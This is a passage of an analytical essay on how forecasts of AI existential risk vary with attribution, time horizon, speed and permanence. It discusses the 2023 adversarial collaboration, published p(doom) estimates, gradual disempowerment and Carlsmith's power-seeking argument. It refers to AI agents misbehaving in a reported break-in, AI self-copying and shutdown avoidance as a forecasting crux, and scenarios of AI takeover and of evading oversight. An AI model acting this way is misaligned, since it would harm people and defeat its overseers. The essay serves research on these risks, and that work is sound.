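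These are allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the labs do share this challenge, changing OpenAI's culture alone would leave much of the danger in place, and the risk would be partly structural. OpenAI could still have handled the shared problem badly.

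METR and California could both be right. METR did not examine how well the safeguards worked or how training had produced the agents' behavior, since both were outside the agreed scope of its investigation. California's case partly depends on the agents' misbehavior, because OpenAI could have foreseen the attack only if it knew that its models might behave this way.

The break-in fits the "rogue AIs" category of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* on METR's account and the "organizational risks" category on California's. It was too small for Critch and Russell's scheme, which covers harm to a whole society. A much larger version would be Type 2 if OpenAI had believed that the test could not affect outsiders, and Type 4 if it had known the danger and gone ahead. In the repository, the actual break-in would probably be coded as an intentional harm by AI before deployment, since the main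 model involved was internal. Only 13% of the coded risks occur before deployment, and Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems may lead people to miss threats from development itself.

### Does attribution change the size of the risk?

On one view, whether AI, people or institutions cause the harm affects only the remedy. Blaming a terrorist, a company or an AI system doesn't change the chance that humanity dies out, but people need to know the cause to prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misalignment, human misuse, organizational failure and competition may require different safeguards. Restricting access to a chatbot could stop terrorists from using it, but would do little about an arms race between governments that build their own systems. In the Hugging Face case, people who blame the company may want the court orders and financial penalties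 that California is seeking, while those who blame the agents' motives may put more effort into training models that don't cheat.

Dividing a risk into an AI share and a human share can also be misleading. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI race, and that the chance of an AI takeover is 8% with a race and 2% without one. The total risk is then 5%. Preventing the race would lower it by 3 percentage points, to 2%. Perfect alignment would lower it by all 5 points, assuming that only misaligned systems take over. The two reductions add up to 8 points, more than the whole risk, because the remedies would prevent some of the same takeovers. It makes sense to ask how much each remedy would help, but there is no single correct way to split the 5% between AI and people.

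Attribution also changes the size of AI risk, which is not the same quantity as the total risk to humanity. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic this century is 1% without AI and 3% with it, and that in a world with AI every attacker would use it. The risk from AI is 3% if it includes every pandemic planned with AI help, 2% if it includes only the increase that AI causes, and zero if it includes only autonomous AI action. Someone comparing AI with other dangers needs to choose one of these figures, and the 2% is the most useful for deciding whether AI has made the world more dangerous.

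Beliefs about causes can also change a person's estimate of the total risk. Someone who expects the danger to come from malicious individuals may think that police and access controls will contain it, while someone who expects AI systems to work around those controls will probably give a higher estimate. This disagreement is factual, so agreeing on definitions would not remove it. Mistakes about the cause can also raise the real risk by leading people to fix the wrong thing. If Uber had acted on the first explanation of its crash, it could have improved the car's vision system and left the emergency brake switched off.

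## By when: the time horizon of a forecast

A probability of catastrophe also needs a time horizon, which is the period it covers. Two people can agree on what counts as a catastrophe and who would cause it, and still give very different probabilities because one is thinking of the next ten years and the other of the next thousand.

### How a constant risk adds up

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, so the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in those T years is therefore:

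1 − (1 − h)^T

A constant yearly risk of 0.2% comes to about 2% over 10 years, 14% over 75 years and 86% over 1,000 years, so one person could consistently give all three answers. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives almost the same result over a decade, but an impossible 200% over 1,000 years, because it keeps adding risk for years that humanity may never reach.

A p(doom) of 20% with no stated time horizon could imply a yearly risk of about 2.2% if it covers a decade, 0.3% if it covers 75 years or 0.02% if it covers 1,000 years.

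A claim that the risk is negligible also needs a time horizon. In September 2026 the AI newsletter Interconnects called the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. Someone might reasonably ignore a risk of 0.01% a year when planning the next decade, but over 1,000 years it adds up to nearly 10%.

All these calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant. That is roughly true of asteroid strikes, but there are good reasons to doubt it for AI.

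### Risks that come with a transition

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, borrows Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. A step risk spikes during or just after a single event and then stops accumulating.

McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk. Catastrophe follows soon afterward if it goes badly, but an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to prevent later catastrophes. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 also concerned a transition. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he told CNN that he feared AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not what today's models can do.

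For a step risk, the chance of a catastrophe by a given date is the chance that the transition happens by then, multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong. The table compares a constant risk of 0.2% a year with a single transition that has a 20% chance of going wrong. It dates the transition to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, using the forecasts of LEAP's experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their median answers imply that the chance of arrival is roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100.

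| Chance of catastrophe | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of 0.2% a year | 3% | 5% | 8% | 14% | 86% |
| One transition with a 20% chance of going wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | At most 20% |

The two forecasts nearly agree about 2100 but differ widely over 1,000 years. News also affects them differently. If AI progress speeds up and the chance of the transition by 2050 rises from 40% to 60%, the step forecast for 2050 rises from 8% to 12%, even though nobody thinks AI is more dangerous than before. If the danger comes with superintelligence, which arrives well after AI first matches people, every dated figure in the second row is too high.

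McAleese argues that the date also affects how likely the transition is to go wrong, because a later date leaves more time for alignment research. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 30% for a superintelligence built in 2042 and 10% for 2062.

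Delaying superintelligence leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could prevent. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001% a year to existential risk, by Ord's estimates, so they are no reason to hurry. Engineered pathogens and advanced nanotechnology might add much more. By McAleese's figures, a year's delay lowers the total risk as long as these other dangers add less than about 1% a year.

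McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain and accepts that they could be wrong by a factor of ten, which could reverse the conclusion. If the other dangers add 0.3% a year, delay is worthwhile when a year of alignment research removes 1% of risk, but harmful when it removes only 0.1%.

AI may not be purely a step risk. In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and 7 of those percentage points were for takeover by systems that earlier AI systems build, so he expected danger to continue after the first transition. Misuse looks more like a state risk, because as long as a chatbot can help someone design a pathogen, there is a chance each year that someone will try.

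Some people deliberately leave the date out of their forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. This prediction gives a chance of close to 100% that the transition goes wrong, but includes no date. In Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, Yudkowsky asks, "What is this obsession with timelines?" He thinks it is reckless to put off regulation on the grounds that the breakthroughs may be ten years away.

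The conditional figure is the important one for a government deciding whether to let companies build superintelligence. But a person deciding whether to save for retirement needs to know the chance of a catastrophe before they retire. The date also matters to anyone who agrees with McAleese that more time would make the transition safer.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The best evidence on how much of the disagreement is about dates comes from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, published the results in 2024 and published a follow-up article in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

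The institute recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

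| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

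Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100, and many participants said the arguments had not caused the small change. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

The two groups also agreed that powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would very probably exist by 2100. But the concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. Some skeptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people, so they did not see the arrival of AI that is better than people at almost all cognitive work as the dangerous transition.

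The two groups' forecasts were much closer over 1,000 years. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned participants' was 40%, whereas their medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160. But the 1,000-year question also covered a wider range of harms, because "severe negative effects" included major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. Since the horizon and the harm both changed, these medians can't show how much each contributed to the agreement, or whether the groups disagree mainly about when things will go wrong.

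At least two explanations fit the answers. If the skeptics spread their 30% evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3 points would fall before 2100. That is about 19 times the 0.12% they gave to an existential catastrophe in the same period, so most of the harm they expected by 2100 would be survivable. If they instead expected almost no danger until AI displaces humans around 2450, the longer horizon could explain nearly the whole increase. The institute reports only that the skeptics spread their probability "more evenly" than the concerned participants, who placed most of theirs before 2100. Asking both groups about existential catastrophe over 1,000 years, and about the wider set of harms by 2100, would help separate the effect of the longer horizon from that of the wider set of harms.

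The formula for a constant risk fits neither group's forecasts. Extending the skeptics' 0.12% at the same yearly rate gives about 1.5% over 1,000 years, far below their 30%. Extending the concerned participants' 20% gives about 94%, far above their 40%, even though the 1,000-year question included more harms, which should have raised their answer. The concerned participants seem to have had something like a step risk in mind, where most of the danger comes early and is largely over if humanity gets through the transition.

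The institute also asked which events by 2030, called cruxes, would change the participants' minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations like this. The concerned participants would become less worried if no group reported such a finding. One of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants. The skeptics' other main cruxes were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research.

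The institute traced part of the remaining disagreement to broader views of how the world works. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants reasoned from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Events by 2030 are unlikely to settle which is the better starting point for a forecast to 2100.

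The forecasts came from only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The forecasts also date from 2023, before AI agents could work for days without help. Still, the skeptics put the chance of severe harm over 1,000 years at 30%, which is hard to describe as confidence that AI is safe, and many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

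That figure is easy to misread when it appears without its definition. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports the skeptics' 30% in the same list as superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, which comes from a separate, larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A reader could easily think that the same people answered both questions and that only the number of years differed.

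### The personal estimates of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation led other researchers to publish their own probabilities. Evan Hubinger's was over 10% for the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there was about a 50% chance that "we all die" because people develop AI smarter than humans. He set no date for the deaths, but thought that what people do over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome.

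The highest of these figures, a 70% risk of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, is the least certain. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) attributes it to Marcus Williams of OpenAI, citing a report by the news site BeInCrypto.

In October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In November Christiano gave two figures in one lecture, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

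| Who | What happens | Probability | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within a decade | None stated |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | No date | None stated |
| Williams (as reported) | Human extinction | 70% | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | One in three | Within ten years | None stated |
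| Christiano | Misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | About 20% | Within a year | None stated |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 50% | No date | Companies develop AI as fast as they can |

One person could hold all three of the estimates from Hubinger, Irving and Williams, even though they appear to disagree widely. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that nobody regulates or slows AI, and a 70% chance that AI causes extinction within three years in that case. Together these give a 14% chance of extinction (0.2 × 0.7). In the other 80% of cases, they expect everyone to survive the decade but see a 45% chance that AI causes extinction later, which adds 36 percentage points (0.8 × 0.45). This person would put the chance of extinction at 14% within the next decade, 50% with no time limit, and 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI.

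The three researchers probably disagree, but their published figures aren't enough to establish by how much. Hubinger and Turner are easier to compare because they gave estimates for the same harm and horizon. Even so, Hubinger gave only a minimum, "more than 10%", which is consistent with one in three.

A forecast can also be unclear about which event has to happen before the deadline. Suppose a superintelligence takes irreversible control in 2034 and the last humans die in 2040. Hubinger's forecast would be wrong about the decade, because it concerns deaths. Irving's account would fit, because the outcome was decided within ten years. On Greaves's definition, the catastrophe would already have happened in 2034.

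Reports of the estimates often changed or dropped the dates. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out Hubinger's ten-year timeframe. The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) seems to combine his probability with a deadline from Coxon. She had said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would mean about a 4% risk over the first four. If the danger begins with a superintelligence that has yet to be built, the risk before 2030 could be even lower.

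In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejected the idea of extinction by 2030. Someone could agree with him about 2030 and still accept Hubinger's figure if they expected most of the danger to come between 2030 and 2036.

Christiano's lecture caused a similar confusion. Wilkins opened his article by suggesting that a coin toss might be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". But Christiano had given those odds for the fastest possible development of AI, without a date. His one-year figure was 20%, and it covered collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. He has also changed how he dates the risk. In 2023 he gave probabilities for mass death and for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in the ten years after powerful AI arrives. Unlike a forecast for the next year, those probabilities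 didn't depend on how soon it arrived.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

People who write about AI often divide its risks into near-term ones, such as biased hiring systems, and long-term ones, such as extinction. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels mix several factors that can vary independently: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, and how certain and extreme those effects are.

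| Case | AI involved | When the effects come | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring system rejects applicants from a minority | Existing | Now | High | Serious for those affected |
| A superintelligence kills everyone in 2032 | Far more advanced | Within ten years | Low | Extreme |
| A regime uses today's surveillance tools to stay in power for centuries | Existing | From now until far into the future | Low | Extreme |
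| AI tutors in 2090 make students slightly worse at arithmetic | More advanced | In several decades | Low | Mild |

Only the hiring system is near-term in every sense. Extinction in 2032 would usually be labelled a "long-term" risk, even though most people alive today would still be alive then. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, as saying that human extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". In September, Christiano spoke of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In November he gave a numerical estimate for the coming year.

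The labels also misdescribe the participants in the adversarial collaboration. The skeptics placed most of the danger in the distant future, while the concerned participants placed most of it within the lifetimes of people already born.

They also obscure what Marcus and Hubinger disagree about. Marcus objects that constant attention to the end of the world has worsened the harms AI already causes. He and Hubinger disagree mainly about whether the danger is real, a question that evidence about AI could bear on but a preference for the present over the future could not. Their disagreement can sound like a dispute between people who care about the present and people who care about future generations, but Hubinger's forecast covers only ten years, so it also concerns people alive today.

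The labels can also mislead people choosing research projects. McAleese expects alignment experiments on current models to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because its builders are then more likely to use the same techniques. Studying today's chatbots may be the most direct way to work on preventing extinction if superintelligence is five years away, but much of that research may help only with chatbots if superintelligence is a century away and works quite differently.

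## How fast and how lasting: sudden takeover and slow accumulation

How fast a catastrophe happens and how long it lasts both affect whether people count it as existential. A deadline such as 2100 only limits when it happens.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk comes from smaller AI harms that build up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

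Her example of decisive risk is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers, which make it more capable and help it acquire factories and power stations. Each gain leaves people less able to stop it. The harm comes from a single source and reaches every part of society.

In the accumulative case, many different AI systems each do limited damage. The mechanism then has three steps:

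1. The harms interact. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
2. Resilience erodes. Each harm damages something that society would need in a crisis, such as trust, savings or working institutions.
3. A shock that a healthier society would have absorbed spreads from one weakened system to the next, and society collapses.

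Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

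Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI errors that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

The trigger in this story, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, would be a disaster for any society. The scenario therefore gives more support to the claim that weakness makes a large shock much worse, and less to the claim that a small shock could end civilization.

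Most of the argument depends on the harms interacting. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.01% chance each year of meeting a shock big enough to cause collapse, or about 0.5% over 50 years. If each of five harms adds another 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance, the 50-year risk rises to 3%. If each harm doubles the yearly chance instead, the 50-year risk rises to 15%. Either way, any one harm alone would raise the 50-year risk only to 1%, so researchers who study each harm separately can't tell whether the combined risk is 3% or 15%. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of how the harms interact but acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and validate such models.

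### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route that requires neither a collapse nor an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people's labor and cooperation. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

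In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70% of demand. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does people's influence over what businesses make. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the economy more dependent on AI.

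Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less.

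Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that harms every human who adopts it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, as in the machine-run world of 2070. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

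Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would only move the problem from the economy to politics, because people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Aligning each AI system with its operator's wishes would not be enough either, because every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted from what people want. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

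### Who would lose power, and would they let it happen?

A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would then go to the people who own the AI companies. These owners could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The post considers it likely that a few people would end up with extreme power. It doubts that the few dozen people who lead the most important states and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. It estimates that disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

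Defenders of the gradual argument answer that ownership is worth little unless a state enforces it, and that people can keep formal power without being able to use it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in the rates or the spending. Skeptics reply that English kings lost their powers through civil war, execution and the threat of more, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a peaceful, gradual loss of power.

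The post also describes a more persuasive version of the argument, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. In this scenario, many companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend a growing share of the world's resources on their own projects. They dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life, and the few who listen lose ground to their competitors.

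Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes things worse. Past technologies provoked organized resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects similar conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced. The United States, China and the European Union also have such different institutions that AI will probably spread through them at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

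This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but conflict could make the outcome better or worse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, riots help bring about the collapse. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest harder. Resistance seems most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting.

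*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues against the worry about disempowerment that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but doubt they would decide much if politicians relied on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws.

### What each model leads people to count

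Someone who counts only a sudden takeover as an existential risk from AI, and doubts that any AI could defeat humanity, may put the probability near zero even if they expect people to lose most of their influence over the next century. Someone who accepts the accumulative or gradual model would also count that loss if it became permanent, and may see its first stages in existing harms.

In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh rejects such a sharp division because the kinds of harm Gebru studies might compound until they threaten civilization.

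*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models. It treats people as empowered when they see reality accurately, sense what matters to them and act on it. By that standard, a chatbot that leads someone to act on a false belief disempowers them a little. The paper links such cases to the larger argument of Kulveit and colleagues. It predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AI agents working alone. As people lose their places in important institutions, they have fewer ways to influence those institutions.

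Kasirzadeh notes that not all social harms have existential implications, and her model allows for partial recoveries. To count deepfakes toward existential risk, someone would need evidence that deepfakes weaken society's ability to withstand other shocks, and that people don't adapt to them the way they have partly adapted to email spam.

The choice of model also affects policy. Kasirzadeh recommends centralized international control of advanced AI development to prevent a sudden takeover. For slow accumulation, she recommends a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

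### Whether slow change leaves time, and whether it is existential

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slow problems are less urgent because people could study them as they developed and use powerful AI to help solve them, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. The post therefore suggests postponing most work on gradual disempowerment.

However, people may lose the means to correct the problem before they notice it. Suppose their leverage over their government halves every ten years, and economic growth hides the loss for thirty years. By the time they object, they have an eighth of their original leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to mask relative disempowerment in this way. Slow change gives people time to respond only if the warning signs appear while they can still have some effect by striking, voting or withholding taxes.

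Others object that accumulation stretches the word "existential". In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not as several events that add up to something terrible. Read literally, this excludes a slow decline. But a slow decline can also have a decisive moment, such as when the last engineers who can run a power grid without AI retire. If nobody could ever train replacements, that day would be the point of no return. Bostrom and Greaves require the loss to be large and permanent, but they don't require it to be fast.

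A related objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Interconnection might delay recovery by leaving no unaffected region to help rebuild, but that is a weaker claim than saying recovery would be impossible.

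The size of the existential risk depends on whether societies recover from collapse. If the chance of collapse is 15% and societies recover from nine in ten collapses, the existential risk is 1.5%. The other 13.5% is the chance of a global catastrophe from which societies recover. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading when she suggests that her hypothesis could also describe accumulative "catastrophic" risk.

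### What "permanent" means

A loss could be permanent in at least three senses. In the strictest sense, people never recover from it. In a second sense, recovery is unrealistic, even if it remains barely possible. In the loosest sense, they don't recover for centuries.

A world dictatorship that took power in 2050 and fell in 2350 would be permanent in the loosest sense, though not in the strictest, and about twelve generations would live and die under it. Whether there was a realistic route back would depend on why it fell. If its rulers quarreled over the succession, which is common, there was probably a route all along. If the regime could have ended only because a freak solar storm destroyed its computers, there was arguably no realistic route, and people escaped by luck.

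AI could make such luck more necessary. Past dictators needed human supporters, whose loyalty could waver. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. If rebels have a 1% chance of overthrowing a regime each year, it has only a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, the regime has a 74% chance of lasting that long, but it is still almost certain to fall within 10,000 years.

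*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that the "far future" might begin about 100 years after a decision, so a 300-year regime would easily count as a long-term harm. But if people could otherwise flourish for a million years, the regime would take up only 0.03% of that time and may destroy very little of humanity's potential. If some other disaster would have ended humanity by 2650 anyway, the regime would take up half of the time left.

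Suppose a parliament lets AI systems run the courts, the power grid and the national budget. It can legally take this authority back by a simple majority, but nobody else knows how to do the work, and switching the systems off would cause blackouts and food shortages that no government would accept. People still have the legal right to decide but no realistic way to use it. Recovering that ability depends on whether they can still train people to take over and run the human and AI systems side by side during the change.

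### How official definitions treat these cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a scenario where at least one general-purpose AI system is no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that wording. The two definitions can give different answers about the parliament, because it has a clear path to regaining control, by voting to switch the systems off, but the cost would be enormous.

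Neither version requires the loss to be permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between regaining control being "extremely costly" and being "impossible" as critical, because only the second locks in the outcome indefinitely. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the AI safety organization Apollo Research similarly separates "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. A forecast of loss of control is therefore a forecast of existential catastrophe only if it specifies the strict kind.

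The loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers active loss of control, so it also leaves out most gradual disempowerment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that in active cases, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive cases, people delegate decisions because of competition or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The report's finding that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control therefore does not cover the slow route.

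| Standard | Dictatorship that falls after 300 years | Authority that people can revoke only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery ever | Not permanent | Nobody can know yet |
| No realistic route back | Permanent if only a freak event could end it | Permanent if people can't rebuild the ability to take over |
| No recovery for centuries | Permanent | Permanent only if it lasts that long |
| Loss of control in the 2026 report | No, if human rulers command the AI | Fits the wording if nobody can steer the systems, but the chapter leaves passive cases out |

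A dictator who commands AI has not lost control of it, even though everyone else has lost control of their lives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that people could also lose control without AI gaining it, if there were enough disruption. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, for example, neither people nor machines are in charge by the end.

### Evidence of permanence in advance

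Nobody can observe that people will never recover from a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove the collapse is permanent, since it could last for centuries and still be reversible. They argue that anyone who calls a collapse irreversible needs to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed.

A drill could provide part of that explanation for the parliament's AI systems. One region could switch off its AI for a week, with emergency help standing by, while people tried to run the courts and the power grid. If they failed, it would show that they couldn't quickly return to running these services without AI. They might still succeed after ten years of training, so an investigator would also need to know whether anyone could still teach the skills and whether the government could pay for the training. Backup systems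 need checking too, because Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These measures could show how much influence people have lost, but not whether they could regain it. A company that delegates 90% of its decisions to AI might be able to reverse this within a month, while one that delegates only 10% might be unable to because that 10% includes control of its passwords and payments.

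The useful evidence about how long a dictatorship could last would be whether it still needs human soldiers and officials, whether it can replace its AI workforce with exact copies, and whether any rival state survives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the absence of competing states as one reason a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time. Past dictatorships are weaker evidence because they all depended on people.

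A forecast that people will never regain control could be proved wrong, but nobody could ever confirm it. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by attaching a date. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting a forecast that people will not regain control by 2200, which later generations could check.

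## The power-seeking argument under different definitions

The best-known argument that AI could permanently take control from people gives a probability for each of its steps, so anyone can change one definition and see how far the answer moves. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published it in April 2021 as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

### Six premises about 2070

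The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand what they could do with more power over people and the world, and use that understanding in their plans.

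The table lists Carlsmith's premises about what will happen by 2070 and the answers a group of superforecasters gave, as reported in his *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
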